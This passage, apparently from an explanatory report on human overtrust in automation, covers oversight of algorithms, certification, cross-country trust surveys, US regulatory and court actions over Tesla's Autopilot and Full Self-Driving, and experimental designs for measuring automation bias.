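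Suppose a benefits algorithm gets 500 of 10,000 decisions wrong and reviewers catch 100 of the errors, leaving 400. If the agency would have used the algorithm even without human review, the reviewers have prevented 100 mistakes. But suppose the agency could get permission to use the algorithm only by promising human review, and its staff would have made 200 mistakes without the algorithm. Then the promise has led to 200 extra mistakes. The harm Green describes depends on what the agency would otherwise have done, which he could not establish from his survey of policies.

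One reply to Green is that oversight can work if organisations design it properly. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) proposes that overseers need enough power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, control over their own conduct and intentions that suit the role. A clerk with four minutes per case and no access to the applicant's file lacks the necessary power and information, even if the law calls her an overseer. The very experienced radiologists who kept their correct answers despite the software's false alarms show that some people can oversee software effectively.

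Organisations can also plant errors to test oversight before they depend on it. But this is difficult where nobody knows the right answer for years, as when an algorithm predicts whether a prisoner will reoffend.

Green allows that oversight could work, but he wants agencies to justify using an algorithm, show evidence that the proposed oversight is effective, and get democratic approval before they adopt it. The main disagreement is therefore about who has to supply the evidence, and when. Green would put the burden on the agency, much as Horizon campaigners would put it on the prosecutor.

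### When an institution's approval is good evidence

Most people cannot test a medical robot or an accounting program, so they judge it by the institutions around it. Aroyo and colleagues connect this to institution-based trust, a term from research on online shopping. It means the belief that the structures needed for a good outcome are in place. A shopper may trust an unfamiliar website because banks refund fraudulent payments, and a patient may trust a robot because a regulator approved it. Aroyo and colleagues also suggest that people who are sceptical of their country's health system may be sceptical of its robots, even useful ones.

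Approval is good evidence of safety only if unsafe systems are much less likely to get it than safe ones, and users may not be able to tell from a certificate whether that is true. Suppose 80 of every 100 systems that companies submit are safe. If a certifier approves 95% of the safe systems and 20% of the unsafe ones, it approves 76 safe systems and four unsafe ones, so 95% of approved systems are safe. If it instead approves 80% of the unsafe systems, only about 83% of approved systems are safe, barely more than the 80% before certification.

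The certifier must also have tested the version and the use in question. A certificate for a hospital robot that carries linen is weak evidence that it can lift a patient, and an update can make a certificate out of date. Approval is more convincing if the certifier is independent and keeps receiving reports of failures after the product goes on sale. The CE mark is the sign that a product meets EU rules. Under the EU AI Act, providers of most of the listed high-risk systems assess their own compliance before applying the mark, so a user would be wrong to take it as proof of independent testing.

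The owner's standing is even weaker evidence. The Post Office had earned its trusted name over a long history of delivering letters and running branches, which was little indication of the quality of its software. It also had money and a reputation to lose if Horizon proved faulty. An owner's assurance is more credible when the owner would bear the consequences of being wrong, but for years these fell on the subpostmasters.

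Liability law can make the responsible party compensate victims. Aroyo and colleagues describe this as a way of building trust, since victims know they will get redress. They add that a manufacturer that emphasises safety may face greater liability, because EU law judges a product by the safety people are entitled to expect. They also say researchers need to find out whether liability makes companies more careful. If it doesn't, people may reasonably expect compensation and still overtrust the machine.

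### Trust across countries

Culture could affect how readily people trust automation. *The Effect of Culture on Trust in Automation* (Chien, Lewis and colleagues, 2018) compared people in the United States, Taiwan and Turkey, which the researchers chose to represent three types of culture from social psychology. In "dignity" cultures a person's worth does not depend on others' opinions, in "face" cultures it depends on respect within a social hierarchy, and in "honour" cultures people must defend their reputation. Participants did the same task with an automated aid for detecting targets, while the researchers varied the aid's reliability and the workload.

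Trust initially differed between the three countries, but changes in reliability and workload had broadly similar effects in each. This suggests that experience with a system affects people's trust in much the same way across countries, even if they begin with different expectations.

A later experiment by Chien and colleagues (2020) measured both how much people trusted automation and how they used it. In it, 120 participants from each of the same countries used route-planning software. One version highlighted conflicts between routes for people to fix, another rerouted if people approved, and a third highlighted the conflicts and rerouted with their approval, so they could see the reason for rerouting. The results supported the predicted cultural differences. Chien and colleagues propose that people decide whether to use automation mainly from the information it displays, and rely on trust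 when it displays too little. If so, a clearer display could reduce the effect of culture.

These experiments used only one country for each type of culture, so they cannot separate the effects of culture from those of schooling, income or familiarity with computers. The nine-country aircraft experiment had a similar limitation.

Surveys cover far more countries but usually measure only what people say. For *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. Overall, 46% of respondents were willing to trust AI. The figure was 57% in emerging economies and 39% in advanced ones.

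These figures do not show that people in emerging economies overtrust AI. People there may have good reason to trust it, for example if the alternative is a long journey to see a doctor. Also, if a chatbot makes more mistakes in Swahili than in English, the same level of trust could be well calibrated in London but too high in Nairobi.

In the same survey, 66% of employees who used AI at work said they had relied on its output without evaluating it. This is a closer measure of over-reliance than a trust rating, but it includes people who accepted a harmless suggestion for the wording of an email. The finding that 56% said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI is more informative, though people can only report the mistakes they noticed.

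Exposure to AI could explain part of the gap in trust between countries. People in emerging economies used AI more than people in advanced economies, and more of them reported some training in it (50% compared with 32%). Suppose that in two countries 60% of AI users trust it and 30% of non-users do. If 80% of people use AI in the first country and 40% in the second, overall trust will be 54% in the first and 42% in the second, a gap due entirely to the difference in use.

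Comparing only people who use AI equally often would remove this difference, but it could hide a real effect of culture. If people in one country use AI more because their culture is more favourable to technology, their greater exposure is part of how culture affects trust. A single survey also cannot show whether using AI made people trust it or trust led them to use it. The respondents came from online panels, which in poorer countries probably over-represent educated city-dwellers, who may be more enthusiastic about AI than the rest of the population.

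Evidence about robots comes from fewer parts of the world. Of the 34 articles that de Souza and colleagues reviewed, 25 came from Western Europe, North America or East Asia, and none came from Africa, South America or South Asia.

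## How the levels combine in partly automated cars

Many new cars can steer, accelerate and brake for themselves while the person in the driver's seat remains legally responsible for driving. US regulators and courts have examined Tesla's cars in particular detail, so overtrust in these cars can be traced from the software to the driver and then to the law.

### What a Level 2 system leaves to the driver

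The Society of Automotive Engineers sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road and step in whenever necessary. The car begins to take over the driving at Level 3, and at Levels 4 and 5 it never needs a person to intervene.

Tesla has sold two Level 2 systems. Autopilot combines cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the vehicle in front, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Tesla intends Autopilot for motorways. Full Self-Driving (FSD) also works on city streets and responds to traffic signals. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023), Tesla says that a driver using Autosteer must keep their hands on the wheel at all times, pay attention to the road and intervene as needed.

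Supervising gets harder as the system gets more reliable. Suppose a system needs help once every 5,000 miles. At 50 miles an hour, a driver has to watch for 100 hours to catch one failure, and may then have only a few seconds to act. Unlike a pharmacist, who can put off checking a bottle until she has time, a driver who looks away at the wrong moment can't check later. Long periods without a failure also encourage complacency.

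### How drivers become confident

In 2016 Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, tried Autopilot in a Model X and praised it in an email. Kahn and colleagues quote him as saying he "got so comfortable" that he missed exits while absorbed in emails and calls. He knew this was not a recommended use and said so.

Within weeks, a driver died in the first fatal US crash involving Autopilot. The system had failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky, and the driver had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. This is strong evidence of over-reliance, but it doesn't show whether he thought the car could detect the trailer or simply expected the road to stay clear.

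Kahn and colleagues cite studies in which drivers who learnt about driver assistance only by using it began to misuse or misunderstand it after a few drives. At least one study also found that people who had first used a more capable system carried their trust in it over to other, possibly less capable systems. A related problem arises when cars update over the internet, because a car may behave differently from one day to the next and its owner may get only written notes, with no training or test. Drivers who know the limits of the old version may then be unaware of where the new one fails.

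### What the US regulator found

In August 2021 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into 11 crashes in which Teslas using Autosteer had hit stationary emergency vehicles or been involved in incidents near them. It eventually reviewed 956 crashes. About half were irrelevant, were another driver's fault or had too little data to judge, according to NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024). The other 467 fell into three groups.

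| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| The car hit something in its path that an attentive driver had time to respond to | 211 |
| The car left the road in slippery conditions | 145 |
| The car left the road after the driver had turned off Autosteer by accident | 111 |

NHTSA identified at least 13 crashes involving deaths in which foreseeable misuse by the driver played an apparent part.

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports how long the hazard was visible in the 109 frontal crashes for which the agency could estimate it. The hazard was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them, and for at least ten seconds in 19 of those 59. A car at 60 miles an hour covers about 440 feet in five seconds. Among 135 incidents with data on how the driver responded, 82% of drivers either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact.

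These figures cover only crashes, so they leave out the times when Autopilot users stepped in successfully. There are also no comparable figures for people driving without automation, who also hit things they had time to see. Without both, nobody can calculate from this analysis how much Autopilot increased inattention.

Some drivers made a different mistake and switched off Autosteer by accident when they turned the wheel too hard. The cruise control stayed on, so the car kept its speed and drifted out of its lane. These drivers may have understood what Autosteer could do but not known that it was off. In 43 of the 55 such crashes that NHTSA examined most closely, the car crashed less than five seconds after Autosteer switched off.

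### Weak monitoring and a permissive design

The best evidence against the design is that drivers crashed even though they had satisfied Tesla's checks on their engagement, so the checks had accepted drivers who were not paying enough attention. A driver can read a message with a hand on the wheel, and a car that monitors only the driver's hands can easily fail to detect this.

NHTSA also compared Autopilot with other manufacturers' Level 2 systems. Autopilot resisted when drivers tried to adjust the steering, and then switched Autosteer off. The other systems NHTSA tested paused their steering and resumed it afterwards, so drivers could make small corrections without turning the system back on. Tesla's approach can teach drivers not to adjust the steering. NHTSA called Tesla an industry outlier for combining weak checks on drivers with a system that was easy to switch on and did much of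 the driving.

Reminders to pay attention have some effect. In a study published in 2024 by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, 14 people drove a Tesla for a month. They generally responded to its reminders, but the longer they used Autopilot, the sooner they took their hands off the wheel again after a reminder ended. The group was too small to show how common this is, but the study illustrates how a driver can learn to meet a monitoring system's requirements without becoming more attentive.

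Kahn and colleagues nevertheless classify the Tesla case under "user" and recommend qualification standards to ensure that people understand the system, whereas NHTSA faulted the controls. The two diagnoses suggest different remedies. A test might help a driver who thinks Autopilot can detect every stationary vehicle, but McNeill would presumably have passed it. Kahn and colleagues recognise that poor interfaces can lead even knowledgeable users to rely too much on a system, and that Americans tend to blame crashes on the driver. Their classification could reinforce this habit, although they call for ways to prevent misuse as well as for better-informed users.

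### The 2023 recall

In December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars to update their software over the internet. It wrote that Autosteer's controls might not be sufficient to prevent "driver misuse", but did not agree with NHTSA's analysis. Depending on the car, the update made visual alerts more prominent, made Autosteer simpler to switch on and off, and added checks when people used it away from motorways. It also suspended Autosteer for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

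By January 2026 about 98.8% of the cars had the update, according to figures in NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). This is an excellent rate for a recall, but it measures installation, and drivers' attention may have changed much less.

In April 2024, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate, citing crashes of updated cars and its own preliminary tests. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 such crashes, none with a reported injury. Tesla had also told the agency that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers could easily reverse that part. An optional safeguard is likely to miss many of the drivers who need it most, because overconfident drivers see little reason to turn it on.

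The 20 crashes do not show that the update was useless. To tell whether it reduced the risk, NHTSA would need to know how far people drove with Autopilot before and after the update, and on what kinds of road.

### Names and publicity

NHTSA thought that the name "Autopilot" might lead drivers to overestimate the system. Other manufacturers generally use words such as "assist" or "team", which imply that the driver still has to take part in the driving. But NHTSA's crash analysis could not separate the effect of the name from the effect of the car, because every driver in it was exposed to both.

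Surveys can isolate the effect of a system's name more easily. In 2019 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety asked over 2,000 drivers about Level 2 systems, giving them only the product names. Of those asked about Autopilot, 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with at most 33% for any of the other four names. Some respondents had probably already heard of Tesla's system, so its reputation may account for part of the gap. Owners also see warnings that the respondents did not, and the survey measured beliefs rather than driving.

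California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) acted against Tesla over its marketing. SCVNews' *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension After Administrative Case* reports that from May 2021 Tesla's website advertised a system that could make trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". None of the cars could drive themselves. After a hearing in July 2025, an administrative judge found that Tesla had broken state law. Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026) quotes the finding that Tesla was "intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers".

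The DMV adopted the findings in December 2025 and gave Tesla 60 days to stop using the word "Autopilot". California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) records that Tesla had done so by February 2026 and avoided a 30-day suspension of its licence to sell cars. Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to the name Full Self-Driving. Carscoops' *Tesla Complied With California Regulators Then Sued Them Anyway* (2026) reports that Tesla also discontinued Autopilot altogether in the United States and Canada.

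Tesla is challenging the ruling in court, arguing that the DMV never proved consumers were confused, according to Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse ‘Full Self-Driving’ false advertising ruling*. The survey suggests confusion is likely, but it does not show how many buyers believed the advertisements or how many drove less carefully as a result.

In a separate case, a federal appeals court in October 2026 broke up a class action accusing Tesla of deceiving buyers about self-driving. Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes* reports that the court did so because nobody had proved that all the buyers saw the same statement on Tesla's website. Researchers trying to estimate how publicity affects drivers face the same difficulty, since some owners read every announcement and others read none.

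Publicity continues to suggest that full autonomy is near. In December 2026 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, told shareholders that people would very soon be able to fall asleep in the car and wake up at their destination, as Teslarati's *Tesla Assisted Driving gets partial approval in China, but it's still hands-on* (2026) reports. A driver could easily take a prediction about a future version as evidence about the present one. Tesla has a financial reason to promote FSD, and so does Musk, whose pay award includes a milestone of 10 million active subscriptions, according to Teslarati's *Tesla FSD HW3 owners got the Elon Musk answer they've waited for* (2026). In China and Europe, Tesla sells the system under a more accurate name, "Tesla Assisted Driving". Comparing drivers there with Americans would not isolate the effect of the name, though, because roads and rules also differ. In China,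 for example, drivers must keep their hands on the wheel.

### The Benavides verdict

On 25 April 2019, George McGee drove his Tesla through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 miles an hour while bending down to look for a phone he had dropped. The crash killed Naibel Benavides, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the car had Autopilot.

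In August 2025 a federal jury put 33% of the blame on Tesla and ordered it to pay $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. The jury decided that the way Tesla designed and introduced Autopilot had helped make drivers inattentive, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*. The 33% is Tesla's share of legal responsibility, not the share of McGee's inattention that Autopilot caused, which nobody could measure.

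The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. In September, Angulo and Benavides's estate replied that the jury had heard enough evidence to conclude that Tesla misled McGee about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). In November, Tesla asked the Eleventh Circuit appeals court to set the verdict aside, arguing that the driver's recklessness, not a defect in the car, caused the crash (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

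Tesla can be liable even though McGee was reckless. A driver may know that he should not look for his phone and still be more willing to do it because the car is steering. If manufacturers can foresee this, the legal question is how far they must go to prevent it. Tesla argues that carmakers do not "insure the world against harm" from reckless drivers (Jalopnik, *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Judgement Over Fatal 2019 Autopilot Crash*).

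Liability could also affect the design of future cars. If drivers bear the whole cost of crashes, a manufacturer has less financial reason to improve its monitoring. Curley (2026) reports in *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation* that an association of plaintiffs' lawyers told the appeals court that damages encourage safer products. That is plausible, but the lawyers have an interest in saying so, and the verdict cannot have caused the 2023 recall, which came first.

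### Current investigations of Full Self-Driving

In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded an investigation into how FSD performs in poor visibility. FSD relies only on cameras, and glare, fog or dust can impair them. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system either did not detect that visibility was poor or did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's own analysis suggested that a later update might have made a difference in three of the nine. The investigation now covers about 3.2 million cars, according to CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature*.

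These crashes are not necessarily the drivers' fault. In its letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA wrote that drivers may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD or that they needed to intervene. A driver who sees fog cannot tell how much of the road it hides from the cameras. Like the pilots of the 737 MAX, some of these drivers may have lacked information that only the manufacturer could provide.

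NHTSA opened another investigation in October 2025, into reports that cars using FSD had run red lights or driven on the wrong side of the road. By December it was examining 62 complaints, and it said many drivers involved in crashes reported having no warning. Tesla replied that it has repeatedly told drivers that the system cannot drive the car alone and that they must always be ready to take over (Ott, *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*). Like the doctors' courses on AI, this general instruction doesn't cover when the system will fail.

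*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, November 2026) reported further deaths, using federal filings. The government had redacted parts of the records, and a system being on during a crash does not show that the system, or the driver's trust in it, caused the crash. Tesla's count of FSD customers also grew from 1.04 million in the third quarter of 2025 to 1.74 million a year later, so the number of crashes could have risen by two thirds without any change in the risk per customer.

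### Tesla's safety figures

Musk told shareholders in December 2026 that supervised FSD was seven times safer than driving manually. Such figures are hard to interpret because drivers choose when to use the system. Suppose cars crash once per million miles on motorways and five times per million on city streets, whether or not FSD is on. If 90% of FSD miles but only 30% of manual miles are on motorways, cars will crash 1.4 times per million miles with FSD and 3.8 times without it. FSD would appear 2.7 times safer although it made no difference on either kind of road.

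Crash rates also depend on what counts as a crash. NHTSA found that Tesla's cars generally report a crash automatically only if the airbags or similar devices deploy, and Tesla usually bases its published rates on those events. Airbags deploy in only 18% of crashes reported to the police. Comparing Tesla's airbag crashes with all police-reported crashes of other cars would therefore make Tesla look more than five times safer even if the true risk were the same. Comparing Teslas with other Teslas avoids this mistake but does not account for the difference in roads.

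Even a fair comparison would measure the car and driver together, so a low crash rate might mean that FSD rarely makes mistakes or that drivers correct most of them. Drivers could also overtrust FSD even if the crash rate were low. For example, FSD might prevent many ordinary crashes and reduce deaths overall, but still cause some deaths in glare that a more watchful driver would have avoided.

### Four relations between causes

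Causes at different levels can combine in four ways. Suppose drivers look away dangerously often in 4% of journeys when their car has strong monitoring and a neutral product name. A misleading name alone raises this to 6%, and weak monitoring alone raises it to 10%. If both together raise it to 12%, their effects **add**, because the name contributes two percentage points whether monitoring is strong or weak. If both raise it to 20%, weak monitoring **amplifies** the effect of the name. If strong monitoring instead kept the figure at 4% whatever the name, it would **compensate** for a misleading one. One cause **acts through** another when it has its effect by changing the other, as when a court ruling influences drivers only because the manufacturer changes the car in response.

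| Relation | Example in partly automated cars | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Adds to | Publicity increases a driver's confidence on top of the effect of trouble-free journeys | Inferred |
| Amplifies | Weak monitoring makes a driver's overconfidence more dangerous | Inferred from crashes and from comparison with other makers' systems |
| Compensates for | A reminder brings a distracted driver's hands back to the wheel | Shown briefly, in a small study |
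| Acts through | NHTSA's investigation leads to new alerts for drivers by way of Tesla's recall | Shown for the change in software, but not for drivers' attention |

Publicity and experience might also amplify each other. A driver who expects the car to drive itself may take every smooth journey as confirmation, while a sceptic may attribute the same journeys to easy roads. To tell whether the two effects amplify each other or simply add up, researchers would need to compare drivers with and without each influence, and neither the crash records nor the court cases allow this.

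Amplification and compensation can describe the same facts. If a misleading name does harm only when monitoring is weak, one could say that weak monitoring amplifies the name's effect or that strong monitoring compensates for it. Either way, improving the monitoring would help even if the name stayed.

An influence that acts through several steps can fail at any of them. The recall reached nearly all the cars, for example, but may not have changed how closely drivers watched the road.

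Drivers also compensate for the system. When an attentive driver corrects its mistakes, the journey ends safely and the crash statistics stay low. If the driver and the public credit the car alone for that record, they may conclude that it no longer needs the driver's attention.

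## Experiments and surveys that cover several levels at once

Researchers can test whether causes amplify each other by randomly assigning combinations of them in an experiment, which they cannot do with crash records or court cases. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the strength and persistence of automation bias appear to depend on the task, the interface and accountability. Studying each factor separately would not show how they combine.

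Suppose hospital staff accept 50% of a diagnostic system's wrong outputs when they have a plain display and five minutes per case. One study adds a display of the evidence behind each output, and another keeps the plain display but allows ten minutes per case. In each study, the figure falls to 45%. If the two effects add up, making both changes would reduce it to 40%. But it might fall to 20%, because staff need time to read the evidence. Neither study can show which would happen, because no participants had both the evidence and the extra time.

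### Assigning several causes at once

In a factorial experiment, researchers randomly assign people to groups that cover every combination of the causes they want to study. Two displays and two time limits, for example, make four groups. The researchers can then compare the effect of the display on people who have five minutes with its effect on people who have ten. Because assignment was random, they can treat both effects, and the difference between them, as causal for those people and that task.

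Researchers can also assign people to some organisational conditions in a laboratory. In *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), 180 people made decisions with AI advice under different incentive schemes. Dynamic incentives reduced over-reliance and improved performance, while static incentives led people to pursue the reward at the expense of the task. This is good evidence that incentives can cause over-reliance, although a payment in an experiment is a weak substitute for a salary and a career.

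Interactions are much harder to detect than separate effects. With two causes and equal groups, an interaction estimate has twice the standard error of the estimate of either cause's average effect, because it compares four quarters of the sample instead of two halves. Detecting an interaction half as large as the average effect therefore takes 16 times as many people. Beck and colleagues report that allowing for interactions among their three randomised conditions did not meaningfully change their results, but even 2,784 people may be too few to rule out small interactions.

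Researchers can almost never assign people to different laws or chains of command, but they can describe them in a vignette experiment, where people read about a situation whose details vary at random. For example, participants in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) imagined assessing loan applications with either an AI or a human colleague. They then read that an audit had blamed their team for discriminatory lending, and rated their own responsibility from 0 to 100. Because the researchers assigned the teammate, the experiment can show how the description affects the responsibility people claim, but not whether people who feel more responsible check more carefully.

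A conjoint experiment varies many features of a description at once. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) used one to study what makes US military officers trust AI in strategic decisions, and found that technical, operational and oversight considerations all mattered. An experiment described in Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify* varied nine attributes of military AI, including how it is used and overseen. Even with two versions of each attribute, there would be 512 combinations, so very few people would see any particular one. Researchers can estimate each attribute's average effect with a modest sample, but they need far more responses to learn how two attributes interact.

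Conjoint experiments can cover the technical and institutional levels together, but they usually measure stated trust or willingness to use a system. Trust ratings predict behaviour poorly, so an officer who says strict oversight would make her trust an AI more might still check its outputs just as often.

### Traits and institutions that researchers only measure

Researchers cannot randomly assign experience, but they can measure experience and attitudes before the experiment, so that the task cannot influence the answers, and then randomly assign the interface. If a new display halves errors among specialists but has no effect on trainees' errors, the display caused the specialists' improvement. Something other than expertise may still explain the difference between the groups.

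Chen and colleagues did not randomly assign people to be trained tutors, and their tutors were 22 years old on average, compared with 39 for the people they recruited online. Differences in how the two groups used the AI could therefore reflect age as well as training. The same problem affects *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, in which participants diagnosed 62.5% of cases correctly when the software was right and 40.0% when it was wrong. The effect of the software's accuracy depended on whether participants had completed their training (*p* = 0.031), but those who had were probably also older and more confident.

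*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) shows why it helps to include people working without AI. On cases where the AI was wrong, clinicians were right 62% of the time without its help and 50% with it. Their error rate was already 38% without the AI, so the AI accounts for only 12 points of the 50% error rate. With selective prediction, which withholds low-confidence outputs, accuracy was 55%.

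Clinicians with experience of AI seemed to benefit more from selective prediction. Their accuracy rose from 52% to 61%, the same as without AI, while the accuracy of clinicians without that experience rose only from 52% to 55%. But the uncertainty ranges for the 61% and 55% figures overlap widely (40–79% and 42–67%), so this is very weak evidence that the two groups differ.

Comparisons of existing institutions have the same limit. Before statistical adjustment, the West Point cadets studied by Kahn and colleagues followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of the trials analysed, compared with 9.0% for civilians. The cadets rejected right advice about as often as the civilians did (44.4% and 45.1%), so they were not simply more sceptical of all advice. The researchers randomised the advice but not attendance at the academy, so they cannot separate the effects of its teaching from those of its admissions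 or discipline.

### Trials in workplaces

In a cluster-randomised trial, researchers randomly assign whole groups, such as all the patients of one doctor or all the staff of one hospital. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes trials that randomise by healthcare provider or by institution. If researchers randomly choose which hospitals adopt an accountability rule, and enough hospitals take part, they can attribute a later difference between the groups to the rule. They still measure the staff's expertise and attitudes rather than assigning them.

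*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians in Kenya with and without an AI tool that warned them of possible mistakes. Clinicians with the tool made meaningfully fewer clinical errors. The setting was more realistic than a laboratory task, but the study covered only one care provider, Penda, so it cannot show how the effect depends on the employer. Over-reliance on the tool could also have caused some new errors, even though the total fell.

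Experiments that randomly assign individual cases can give misleading results. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, discuss an experiment in which a Wisconsin judge saw a computer's risk score for even-numbered cases only. They point out that a judge who sees scores in only half of her cases may ignore them so that she treats all defendants consistently.

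In one of their models, the judge's chance of following a score that contradicts her own view is *b* + *a* × *s*, where *s* is the share of her past cases that came with a score. If *b* is 30% and *a* is 40%, she will follow 70% of such scores when she sees a score in every case, but only 50% when she sees one in half of her cases. If following every score would raise the share of defendants she detains by 20 percentage points, giving her scores in all cases would raise it by 14 points. An experiment that gives her scores in alternate cases would find an effect of only 10 points. Researchers could avoid this error by giving some judges scores for all their cases and other judges none.

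An experiment that shows the judge scores in only half of her cases can also overestimate their effect, if she stops responding to "high risk" warnings when she sees too many. Raji and Liu's simulations show that such errors could be large, but Raji and Liu assumed these patterns of behaviour, so the results do not establish how real judges respond.

People's reliance also changes as they use a system. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with this. They propose a design in which some people always have the aid, some never do, and the others start or stop using it at different times. It separates three effects:

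- The immediate effect compares people using the aid for the first time with people who have never had it.
- The habituation effect compares long-term users with first-time users.
- The skilling effect compares people who have just lost the aid with people who never had it.

The total effect of the aid is the immediate effect plus the habituation effect. For example, an aid might raise accuracy by eight percentage points at first, and habituation might then lower it by five. A trial that measured only the total would show a gain of three points but not that users were becoming complacent. If people who had just lost the aid were four points less accurate than people who had never used it, the aid had probably also eroded their skills.

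### A model with three levels

Researchers can analyse all these influences together with a multilevel model, which allows for the fact that people in the same organisation tend to behave alike. Suppose person *j* in organisation *k* sees wrong output *i*. The log-odds that they accept it, meaning the natural logarithm of the chance of accepting it divided by the chance of rejecting it, are

β₀ + β₁*D* + β₂*X* + β₃*Z* + β₄*DX* + β₅*DZ* + β₆*XZ* + *u*ⱼₖ + *v*ₖ

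Here *D* is the design, *X* a personal trait and *Z* an institutional condition. The random terms *u*ⱼₖ and *v*ₖ represent how readily that person and that organisation accept outputs for reasons outside the model. Researchers often add a similar term for each output, since some errors are harder to spot than others.

Let *D* be 1 when the display shows evidence and 0 when it is plain, *X* be 1 for an expert and 0 for a novice, and *Z* be 1 where staff must explain a random sample of their decisions and 0 otherwise. With the invented coefficients β₀ = 0.8, β₁ = −0.2, β₂ = −0.6, β₃ = −0.1, β₄ = −0.4, β₅ = −0.3 and β₆ = −0.3, a typical person in a typical organisation would accept the following shares of wrong outputs.

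| Percentage of wrong outputs accepted | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Plain display, no rule | 69 | 55 |
| Evidence, no rule | 65 | 40 |
| Plain display, accountability rule | 67 | 45 |
| Evidence and accountability rule | 55 | 25 |

The product *DX* captures whether the effect of the design depends on the person. Without the rule, evidence lowers the odds of accepting a wrong output by 18% for a novice and 45% for an expert. One reason might be that an expert can see when the evidence does not support the output.

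*DZ* measures whether the effect of the design depends on the institution. Evidence cuts a novice's odds by 39% with the rule in place and by 18% without it, perhaps because people read evidence more carefully when they may have to explain a decision.

*XZ* shows whether the institution's effect depends on the person. With a plain display, the rule cuts an expert's odds by 33% but a novice's by only 10%. The rule may make both try harder, but the novice still cannot recognise most errors. If β₆ were positive, the rule would help novices more and so partly compensate for their lack of skill.

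If all three products are zero, the causes add up on the log-odds scale, but not necessarily in percentage points. In the earlier example of the misleading car name and weak monitoring, the effects added up in percentage points (4% with neither fault, 6% and 10% with one, 12% with both). Adding them on the log-odds scale would predict 14.5% with both faults, so the model's interaction term would be negative. Researchers should therefore publish the predicted percentages as well as the coefficients.

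The model also cannot show one cause acting through another. If a regulator's ruling makes a manufacturer change its display, the ruling affects users through *D*. Assigning displays at random breaks the link between the ruling and the display. To study this indirect effect, researchers would have to randomise only the institutional rule, let organisations choose their own displays, and measure the displays and then the users' behaviour.

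### Many people in few organisations

A study can include thousands of people and still say little about institutions. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in people's behaviour that lies between organisations. When researchers randomise whole organisations of *m* people each, they need more people than they would if they randomised individuals, by a factor called the design effect:

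1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC

Suppose 1,000 clinicians take part and the ICC is 0.05. If they work in 40 hospitals with 25 participants each, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.05 = 2.2. A comparison of hospitals with and without an accountability rule is then about as precise as a trial that randomised 455 clinicians individually. If they work in four hospitals with 250 participants each, the design effect is 13.45, and the equivalent number falls to about 74.

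| How researchers assign the rule to 1,000 clinicians | Effective sample | Smallest difference the trial would probably detect |
|---|---|---|
| To individuals | 1,000 | 9 percentage points |
| To 40 hospitals | 455 | 13 percentage points |
| To 4 hospitals | 74 | 32 percentage points |

The last column assumes that each clinician judges one wrong output, that about half accept it, and that researchers want an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Even 32 points is optimistic for four hospitals because, with only two under each rule, one unusual head of department could produce the whole result. Recruiting more clinicians in the same four hospitals would hardly help, because the effective sample can never exceed 4 / 0.05 = 80.

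Multi-country experiments have the same weakness. Researchers can establish the effect of something they randomise within each country, such as the advice people see, but they do not randomise the country itself. Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries. If the ICC were 0.05, those 9,000 people would provide only as much information as about 177 independent respondents for testing whether some feature of a country, such as its laws, affects reliance. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, and found that participants were just as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as a fair one. This is strong evidence about how such professionals respond to biased advice, but any difference between the two countries could have dozens of explanations.

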